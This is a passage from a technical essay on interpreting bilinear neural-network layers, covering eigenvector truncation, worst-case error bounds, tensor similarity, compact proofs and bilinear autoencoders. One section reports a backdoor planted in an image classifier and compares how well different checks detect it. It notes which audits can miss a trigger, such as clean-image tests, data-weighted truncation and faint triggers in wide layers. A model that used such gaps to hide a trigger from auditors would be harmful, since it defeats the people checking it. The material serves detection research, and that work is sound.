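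Suppose one direction holds 20% of the squared length of an average unit-norm input, and another holds 0.1%. An eigenvalue of 0.05 on the first direction contributes 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the output on average, while an eigenvalue of 0.65 on the second contributes 0.65 × 0.001 = 0.00065. Truncation would discard the 0.05 eigenvalue first, although it contributes about 15 times as much on this data.

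A direction that is rarely active in the data can still matter to someone who chooses the inputs. Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this on an MNIST classifier trained without regularization. Some of its eigenvectors had learned patterns on the outer edge of the image, in pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the samples. The researchers used these patterns to build masks from the weights alone and added the masks to ordinary digits. The classifier then mistook the images for the targeted digit more often than it did with randomly scrambled masks. A truncation that removed the edge patterns would hide this weakness from anyone studying the truncated layer.

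### Truncation weighted by the data

One can build the data into the truncation itself. Let C^½ be the symmetric square root of C and write x = C^½z, so that z has an average squared projection of 1 in every direction. Then

xᵀQx = zᵀ(C^½QC^½)z,

and we truncate the matrix in brackets instead of Q. The step is the same as absorbing the learned gains of RMSNorm, with C^½ in place of Γ. If the new matrix has eigenvalues μᵢ and eigenvectors wᵢ, the output is the sum of the terms μᵢ(wᵢ · z)². Since (wᵢ · z)² averages 1, μᵢ is simply the average contribution of its pattern. In the example above, if the two directions are eigenvectors of C as well as Q, the new eigenvalues are 0.01 and 0.00065, and truncation keeps the busy direction.

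For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance C, the output has mean tr(CQ) and variance 2 tr(CQCQ), by the formulas of Mathur and colleagues. In terms of the new eigenvalues μᵢ, these are Σμᵢ and 2Σμᵢ². By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, keeping the k largest μᵢ in absolute value leaves less error variance than any other description with k squared patterns.

This gain has several costs. The most serious is the guarantee for unit-norm inputs, because the worst error rises from 0.05 to 0.65 in the example. What remains is a bound that depends on how unusual the input is:

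|error| ≤ |μ_{k+1}| · xᵀC⁻¹x.

The factor xᵀC⁻¹x has mean d over the data. For a unit vector along the silent direction, the factor is 1/0.001 = 1,000, and the bound becomes 0.00065 × 1,000 = 0.65. If the data have no component in some direction, C has no inverse and the bound covers only the remaining directions.

The patterns also become harder to compare because, as functions of the original input, they are C^(−½)wᵢ, and these vectors generally aren't orthogonal. They change with the dataset too, so the analysis no longer depends only on the weights. Dooms and colleagues' truncation algorithm uses no data, but they list adding input statistics to the decomposition as ongoing work.

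C also records only averages of products, so it can underrate a pattern that is rare but strong. Suppose the busy direction has a squared projection of 0.2 on every input, while the silent one has a squared projection of 0.5 on one input in 500 and zero on the rest, which averages to the same 0.001 as before. When the silent direction appears, its eigenvalue of 0.65 adds 0.325 to the output. Its root-mean-square contribution is about 0.015, larger than the constant 0.01 from the busy direction, but the weighted truncation scores it about 15 times lower. Features in language models are often rare and strong, so a truncation weighted by a covariance matrix estimated from text could keep the wrong eigenvectors even when the only goal is a small average error on that text.

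### Comparing two layers over all Gaussian inputs

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose an average-case measure that needs no dataset. Their tensor similarity is the cosine similarity of two functions f and g,

sim(f, g) = E[f(x) · g(x)] / √( E|f(x)|² · E|g(x)|² ),

averaged over inputs with independent standard Gaussian entries. It lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

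For polynomials, one can compute these averages exactly. A theorem of Isserlis turns the average of a product of Gaussian entries into a sum over all ways of pairing the entries up. Two quadratic forms xᵀAx and xᵀBx have four input indices between them, which allow three pairings. Two of them match the indices of A with those of B, and the third matches each matrix's indices with each other:

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A) tr(B),

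where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For a layer with many outputs, one adds up the result over the outputs.

The same formula compares a layer with its own truncation. Let Qₖ = Q − T be the matrix that truncation keeps. Its eigenvectors are at right angles to those of the tail, so ⟨Q, Qₖ⟩ = ‖Qₖ‖² and

sim = (2‖Qₖ‖² + tr(Q) tr(Qₖ)) / √( (2‖Q‖² + tr(Q)²)(2‖Qₖ‖² + tr(Qₖ)²) ).

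If both traces are zero, this reduces to ‖Qₖ‖/‖Q‖, which is 0.63 for the invented spectrum. The traces can change the score drastically, as the same spectrum shows when all 510 small eigenvalues are positive:

| Signs of the 510 small eigenvalues | Tensor similarity | Correlation, Gaussian inputs | Correlation, inputs of fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| All positive | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.997 |

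With positive signs, the exact output averages 25.5 on Gaussian inputs and the truncated output averages zero. Tensor similarity counts this offset as a difference, but correlation ignores it. The correlation on Gaussian inputs differs from the correlation on a sphere because the tail is close to 0.05|x|², which varies with the length of a Gaussian input but is constant on a sphere. For a layer that follows RMSNorm, the last column is the relevant one. The truncation then needs only a constant added, so a similarity of 0.05 would be badly misleading.

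The procedure Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues print for bilinear layers computes 2⟨A, B⟩ but omits the product of traces. Without that product, the positive tail would also score 0.63. They write that their experiments used algorithms like the printed one, so their published scores may omit it too.

For deep networks, an exact average over inputs avoids the hidden part of the tensor norm. For example, it gives zero for the earlier two-layer network whose output is always zero. The efficient recursion still gives this network a positive norm because it symmetrises one layer at a time. Sampling random inputs would give the right answer, but slowly. Epperly and colleagues note that each additional decimal digit typically takes a hundred times as much work.

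Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether a score based on Gaussian inputs predicts how similar two models are on other inputs. They trained one-layer bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions and five random seeds for each. For eight distributions, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the actual outputs. The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, in which three numbers were Gaussian and the fourth was always −10. The fourth number is almost never the second-largest, so the network learns never to choose it, and the researchers suggest that many weights then have no effect on the answer. About 97% of the inputs' average squared length also lies along the fourth coordinate, so a score that weights all directions equally should do badly there. Replacing A and B with C^½AC^½ and C^½BC^½ in the formula would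 account for this imbalance but would require data again. These results are weak evidence about layers with hundreds of inputs, because the networks tested had only four.

### A backdoor that clean images don't reveal

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone trains into a network and can later trigger with a particular input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues put one into a classifier for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The network had a linear embedding of width 128, one bilinear layer with 256 hidden units, and a linear output, without biases or normalization. After ordinary training, they continued training it on a dataset in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The attack worked 96% of the time, and the network still classified 81% of clean test images correctly.

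They compared checkpoints from before and after the attack using several methods. For each method, they report Δ, the average similarity between checkpoints from the same phase minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different phases. A larger Δ means the method separates the phases more clearly.

| What they compared | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
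| Tensor similarity, all classes | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, class 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The attack is easiest to detect with images that contain the diamond trigger, but only someone who already knows the trigger can make them. Tests on clean images barely detect it. Tensor similarity detects the attack better than clean images do but less well than images with the diamond, and computing it separately for each class points to the class that the attacker chose.

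A change in the class 9 score shows that the network now computes something different for that class, but the cause could be innocent. In an earlier experiment on the same architecture, the researchers introduced the digits in stages and then removed and restored the 9. The class 9 scores separated the stages with 9s in the training data from those without, and a control stage of further training on all ten digits did not disturb the pattern. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always produce such a shift. The method requires a trusted earlier checkpoint, and the paper gives no threshold for raising an alarm. To find out what had changed, one could subtract the old interaction matrix for class 9 from the new one and look at the leading eigenvectors of the difference, which might show the diamond.

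If truncation discarded the trigger's pattern, testing accuracy on clean images would not detect the loss. Weighting by the covariance of clean images would make that loss more likely.

### Narrow mechanisms and broad tails

A Gaussian average can miss a mechanism that occupies a single direction in a wide layer. If a layer has 512 eigenvalues, half of them +1 and half −1, discarding one of the positive ones leaves a layer whose similarity to the original is about 0.999. Yet an input along the missing eigenvector now produces 0 instead of 1. The worst-case bound reflects this error because τ is 1.

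A high similarity limits τ only weakly. If s is the similarity computed without traces, then τ can't exceed the tail's Frobenius norm, which is √(1 − s²) times that of Q. To guarantee a worst-case error below 0.05 for this layer, s would have to be at least about 0.999998. The backdoor was easier to detect because it changed one class's interaction matrix substantially, in a network only 128 dimensions wide. A fainter trigger in a wider layer could change the average very little.

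By contrast, the worst-case bound can be small despite a large loss on typical inputs when the tail is broad. In the balanced spectrum, it allows an error of only 0.05, even though 60% of the ordinary variation in the output is gone. The similarity of 0.63 reflects this loss. Both numbers come from the same eigenvalues, so anyone who has computed τ can also report the tail's trace and its share of the squared Frobenius norm with little extra computation.

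## When do a few eigenvectors count as a faithful description of the whole layer?

A truncated layer can be faithful by one standard and fail the rest, because people can mean different things by "faithful". Someone checking a layer for hidden behavior needs a small error on every input the layer can receive. Someone predicting a classifier's answers wants an error smaller than the gaps between its scores. Someone reading the description wants a short list of meaningful items that covers the whole layer.

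For the balanced spectrum in the previous section, the worst-case error is less than 8% of the largest possible output. But it is about 12 times the typical output on a random input, so the bound doesn't determine that output's sign. Conversely, if all ten classes in a classifier have identical tails, every score can be badly wrong without changing any decision, because the errors cancel when the scores are compared. Two eigenvectors are a short description of one feature, but two for each of 2,048 features make a longer list than the layer's own hidden units.

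*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) sets stricter conditions for splitting a network's weights into parts. Each part should be simple, the parts should add up to the original weights, and any single input should need as few of them as possible. Removing the parts an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the output intact. The method splits weight matrices into rank-one parts, and during training an adversary finds the removals that change the output most. The paper applies this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

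Eigenvectors meet some of these conditions well. Their terms add up to Q exactly, and each term is one squared pattern. The discarded terms also pass the removal test on every unit-norm input, without any training. If an adversary multiplies each discarded eigenvalue λᵢ by a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, the output changes by Σ (1 − mᵢ)λᵢpᵢ. No (1 − mᵢ)λᵢ is larger than τ in size, so the change is at most τ. Bushnaq and colleagues can test removals only on sampled text.

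When the spectrum is short, a few eigenvectors can describe one output, but nearly all of them are active on any ordinary input, because the input overlaps at least slightly with nearly every eigenvector. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more components than the matrix has rows or columns, and require that only a few matter at a time. This suits language models because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

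### What τ rules out

If the exact output on a unit-norm input is larger than τ in absolute value, at least part of it must come from the kept eigenvectors. This holds even for untested inputs, including any with a hidden trigger.

A trigger is a change to an input, so we also need to know how much of a change the tail can pass on. Let x and x′ be unit-norm inputs without and with the trigger, and let θ be the angle between them. The matrix x′x′ᵀ − xxᵀ has only two nonzero eigenvalues, sin θ and −sin θ. The tail's contribution to the output therefore changes by at most

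(b − a) sin θ ≤ 2τ sin θ,

where a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of T, including its zeros. The 2 is there because a trigger could move the tail's contribution from −τ all the way to +τ. With τ = 0.05 and a trigger that turns the input by about 6 degrees, the tail can change the output by at most 0.01. A trigger with a larger effect has to change the input's overlap with at least one kept eigenvector.

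Truncation makes the search for triggers much smaller because the truncated output depends on the input only through the k overlaps vᵢ · x. With ten kept eigenvectors, an auditor can search ten dimensions instead of 512. The auditor may still fail to recognize the trigger, since its pattern can be spread over several eigenvectors that also affect the output on ordinary inputs.

The result supports Pearce and colleagues' argument for working from weights. They point out that other ways of tracing circuits rely on a dataset and may fail on inputs unlike it, whereas the eigendecomposition is equivalent to the layer's computation. Whatever an explanation leaves out is then a specific matrix, and one can bound its effect. Their argument holds for a single layer with inputs of known length.

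The error bound grows with the square of the input's length, so that length has to be known. The SVHN classifier with the black-diamond backdoor has no normalization, so a trigger that doubled the length of the embedded image would quadruple the bound. In a transformer, normalization prevents this. LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before rescaling them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that no entry can then exceed √(d − 1) in size before the learned gains, because the entries sum to zero and their squares sum to d. This limit is the same at every depth, however much error has built up before the normalization. Because the squared length is fixed at d, truncating a bilinear layer after LayerNorm adds an error of at most τd at that layer (with any gains absorbed into Q), even if earlier truncations have distorted its input.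 Since the entries sum to zero, one can also project the all-ones direction out of Q before truncating, which never increases τ.

The bound covers only what one layer does with the input it receives. Later layers can amplify a small error, and a trigger can bypass this layer by acting through attention or another layer.

The error bound also covers only the output directions that someone chose to examine. In deep models these usually come from a sparse autoencoder, and Pearce and colleagues list this dependence on data among the limitations of their method. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text may have no feature for a response that ordinary text never produces. Examining directions uᵢ that span the output space partly closes this gap. Any other direction is then a combination u = Σ aᵢuᵢ, and its error is at most Σ |aᵢ|τᵢ, where τᵢ bounds the error for uᵢ. This combined bound is weak when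 u is a small difference between nearly parallel features, because the coefficients aᵢ are then large.

### Judging an explanation by what it proves

Keeping more eigenvectors tightens the error bound but lengthens the description. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses this kind of trade-off to grade explanations. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small attention-only transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, worked out how the networks did it, and used that understanding to prove lower bounds on accuracy. A good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof, where length means the amount of computation.

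| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyze the network's three paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every triple of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use low-rank approximations for two of the paths | 2 million | 61.0% |

The low-rank step closely resembles truncation. Several of the proofs keep only the largest singular value of the matrix that sets how strongly the network attends to each number. That value is about 600 times as large as the next. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks whose matrix was closer to rank one.

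Gross and colleagues also found a case where this approach fails. The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices. Approximating each one separately and assuming that the errors combined in the worst possible way gave an error bound orders of magnitude above the true error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. This problem doesn't arise within a bilinear layer, because one can multiply W, V and P into Q exactly before discarding any eigenvectors, but it does arise between layers.

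*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used the method to choose between rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The researchers built an idealized network from their explanation and certified an answer whenever its lead over the other answers exceeded the largest possible error. One can certify a truncated classifier's decisions in the same way. For the group-operation networks, the check ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the bound too loose, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show which.

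Such proofs have been harder to obtain for larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to produce them automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. The resulting bounds are useful within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the full model. Much of the error arises because features interact inside the nonlinearity, but the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature were acting. That feature accounted for 30% of a neuron's input on average, and an added training penalty raised the share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. A proof for a bilinear layer would not have to count these interactions as error, because the interaction matrix gives them exactly.

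*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. For one output of a bilinear layer, a description with k eigenvectors takes k(n + 1) numbers and has a worst-case error of |λ_{k+1}|, so plotting error against description length shows how much each extra eigenvector reduces the error. Anyone can check a claimed bound τ with a standard matrix factorization, because the bound is correct exactly when neither τI − T nor τI + T has a negative eigenvalue. The check takes on the order of n³ operations and covers infinitely many inputs, which testing individual inputs cannot do.

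The curve on this plot measures only descriptions made of squared patterns, so a layer with a bad curve may still have a short explanation. Exact modular addition, for example, has a flat spectrum, yet a short sum of waves describes it completely.

### Are eigenvectors the right parts?

The concepts in a network need not be orthogonal, unlike the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix. Suppose a layer's output is the sum of two squared features, (f₁ · x)² + (f₂ · x)², with f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The top eigenvector points halfway between the two features, and the other points along their difference. Keeping only the top one gives an output of 1.28 for the input f₁, instead of 1.36. The approximation is quite accurate there, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the layer detects a single blend of f₁ and f₂ rather than two separate features.

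Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to represent a single concept. They expect orthogonality to make eigenvectors hardest to understand when many eigenvalues are significant, which is also when a reader has the most eigenvectors to interpret.

Eigenvectors can also be unstable. If two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their eigenvectors serve equally well. If they are almost equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the eigenvectors a long way. A theorem of Chandler Davis and William Kahan limits the rotation. Let δ be the distance from an eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue of Q, and let Q change by a symmetric matrix of spectral norm ε. In one common version of the theorem, the angle φ between the old and new eigenvectors satisfies

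sin φ ≤ 2ε/δ.

Two of the positive eigenvalues for the digit 5, 0.11 and 0.10, are about 0.01 apart, so for ε = 0.005 the theorem places no limit on how far their eigenvectors can rotate. Changes of this size can cause large rotations. In a matrix with 0.11 and 0.10 on the diagonal, changing the two zeros off the diagonal to 0.005 rotates both eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees. Lowering the 0.11 and raising the 0.10 by 0.005 instead makes the eigenvalues equal, and the eigenvectors become arbitrary.

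The negation feature is much less sensitive to changes in the weights. By the rough estimate given earlier, its eigenvalue of 0.62 is about 0.44 above the bulk of the spectrum, so the same change in the weights could rotate its eigenvector by only 1.3 degrees. The other outlier, −0.66, has nearly the same absolute value, but it doesn't make the eigenvector less stable because the rotation depends on the distance between signed eigenvalues.

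The error bound barely changes even when the eigenvectors rotate freely, because the eigenvalues move by at most ε and so τ stays nearly the same. Two people could therefore analyze nearly identical layers and obtain the same guarantee but report different eigenvectors. When several eigenvalues lie close together and far from the rest, the space spanned by their eigenvectors is stable, and one should interpret that space as a unit.

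#### Do the same eigenvectors come back?

The best evidence against these doubts is that training tends to find the same leading patterns each time. Pearce and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers of several sizes, five times each, and compared the top eigenvectors for each digit across runs. The average cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, and was generally higher for larger models. Two unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, although patterns that all resemble handwriting should score somewhat higher by chance. A cosine of 0.8 to 0.9 still corresponds to an angle of 26 to 37 degrees, so the patterns could be somewhat blended or rotated between runs, and the result comes from small models trained on one simple dataset.

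The patterns also affect behavior, both in the unregularized classifier described earlier and in one trained with noise to make it robust. For the robust classifier, Pearce and colleagues used the leading eigenvectors to design image changes that lowered accuracy and pushed predictions toward a chosen digit. Randomly scrambled versions of the same changes had a weaker effect. The changes did not resemble the eigenvectors, because eigenvectors of different digits overlap and an input along one can activate several. The result shows that the leading eigenvectors contain information about what moves the predictions, but not that each one is a natural unit. Testing one eigenvector directly couldn't show that either, because in the example with f₁ and f₂, moving an input away from zero along the blended eigenvector changes the output more than moving it the same distance along either real feature.

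The clearest evidence that an eigenvector can be the right unit for describing the layer comes from the challenge task, where the researchers knew the labeling rule and the one large eigenvector matched it. That rule compared the input with a single image, so concepts couldn't overlap.

### Parts that are free to overlap

If right angles are the problem, one can look for parts that don't need them. The bilinear autoencoder is one way to do this. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector x, a bilinear autoencoder rebuilds the table of all pairwise products, xxᵀ, from a dictionary of matrices Wᵢ:

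xxᵀ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ, with zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx.

Each unit of the dictionary, called a latent, is a quadratic form like the output of a bilinear layer, and the matrices can overlap freely. The table xxᵀ is the same for x and −x, so it loses the sign of the input, but the output of a bilinear layer without biases doesn't depend on that sign.

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained the first versions of these autoencoders on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. Training a basic autoencoder with 16,384 latents took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card. They measured each latent's density, which runs from 0 (active on one input) to 1 (equally active on all), and could lower it from 0.6 to 0.2 without reconstructing the products any worse. One variant orders the latents by importance, so a reader can truncate the list like a spectrum.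 Another mixes latents, which they used to find groups that work together. They inspected about 50 of these groups, and roughly half had structure that a single direction would miss. One group arranged the first digits of years in an off-center circle. They displayed each group using the leading eigenvectors of its combined matrix, so eigenvectors are still useful for viewing a part of the layer after another method has found it.

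Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, asked how simple the matrices can be. On a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters they compared three kinds of latent:

- An atomic latent is a single squared pattern.
- A composite latent is a weighted sum of a few squared patterns, drawn from a shared collection.
- A quadratic latent has no such limit.

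Quadratic latents reconstructed the activations best and atomic ones worst in every layer tested. Five dimensions were enough to capture most composite latents well. Most quadratic latents had full rank, so the composites were low-rank because of the constraint. This suggests that the natural parts of a model may not be low-rank unless they are forced to be, although the result concerns a model's activations and not the weights of a bilinear layer.

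When components are allowed to overlap, the decomposition is also no longer unique. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%, while the spaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. In the 2025 paper, two basic autoencoders that differed only in their random seed were more than 99% similar as wholes. So the whole is reproducible, but its division into parts is much less so. Dooms and colleagues conclude that one should worry less about which decomposition is true and more about which is interpretable. That is reasonable for someone who wants to understand a model, but two auditors who receive different decompositions will find it harder to check each other's work.

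#### What happens to the bound

A worst-case bound still exists when other patterns replace the eigenvectors, but it is larger and takes more work to find. If X is any symmetric matrix built from the chosen patterns, the largest error on a unit-norm input is the spectral norm of Q − X. An eigenvalue routine can still compute this exactly, but the discarded coefficients alone no longer determine it, because the patterns can overlap. The squared dot products of a unit-norm input with orthonormal patterns add up to at most 1, but with overlapping patterns the sum can be much larger. For example, discarding ten nearly identical patterns, each with a coefficient of 0.05, can cause an error of almost 0.5.

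In the two-feature example, keeping the blended eigenvector leaves an error of at most 0.4. Keeping the real feature f₁ with its true coefficient of 1 leaves an error of up to 1. Doubling the coefficient lowers that to 0.8, the lowest possible with f₁ alone. So a reader who wants real features instead of a blend has to either accept at least twice the worst-case error or keep both features, which leaves no error.

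A bilinear autoencoder gives an error bound for each input, but training it does not give one bound for all inputs, because training minimizes the average error on data. Each output of a bilinear layer is the sum of the products of matching entries of Q and xxᵀ, so replacing xxᵀ with its reconstruction changes the output by at most the Frobenius norm of Q times the Frobenius norm of the reconstruction error. This bound applies to every output of every bilinear layer that reads x, but it can be loose. For the negation feature, whose squared Frobenius norm is roughly 4.2, a squared reconstruction error of 0.1 on a unit-norm input would allow the output to change by about 0.65, as much as the feature's largest eigenvalues. Qwen's layers are not bilinear, so neither autoencoder paper tests how the latents would work as inputs to a bilinear layer.

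### Easy to check, hard to find

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that their tensor similarity makes verifying faithfulness "a solved algebraic problem". They have a good argument. Researchers usually test an explanation by comparing outputs or activations on a sample of inputs, and an explanation can pass while describing a different algorithm that happens to agree with the network on that sample. For networks made of polynomials, the symmetrised coefficients determine the function, so comparing coefficients compares the explanation with the network on all inputs at once.

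The claim is well supported for a single bilinear layer, because the error is a known matrix and its worst case for each output can be found by computing one eigenvalue. The claim is too strong for deep networks, because the efficient method can miss that two networks compute the same function, and a similarity slightly below 1 can still allow a large error on rare inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add that their experiments are better at showing that a function has changed than at identifying which components changed it.

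Even a perfect check of this kind can't show whether the parts are the features the layer was built from, because the measure is designed to ignore every difference in weights that leaves the function unchanged. The pair f₁ and f₂ and the pair of eigenvectors describe the same function, so each scores exactly 1, although only one pair contains those features.

Finding good parts remains very hard, even for the people who built these tools. Logan Riggs, a senior author of the tensor similarity paper, reported in September 2026 that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, even though the MLP layers and attention in these networks are both bilinear, so all the algebra is available. He was struggling to reverse-engineer even one language task and a few toy algorithms. He still recommends tensor transformers to other researchers because, he argues, anyone who can't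 solve a task there is at least confused about an object that is easy to analyze. This is one researcher's experience, but it fits the published results. The best-understood circuit in a bilinear language model is still the negation feature, which sits in a single layer of a small model.
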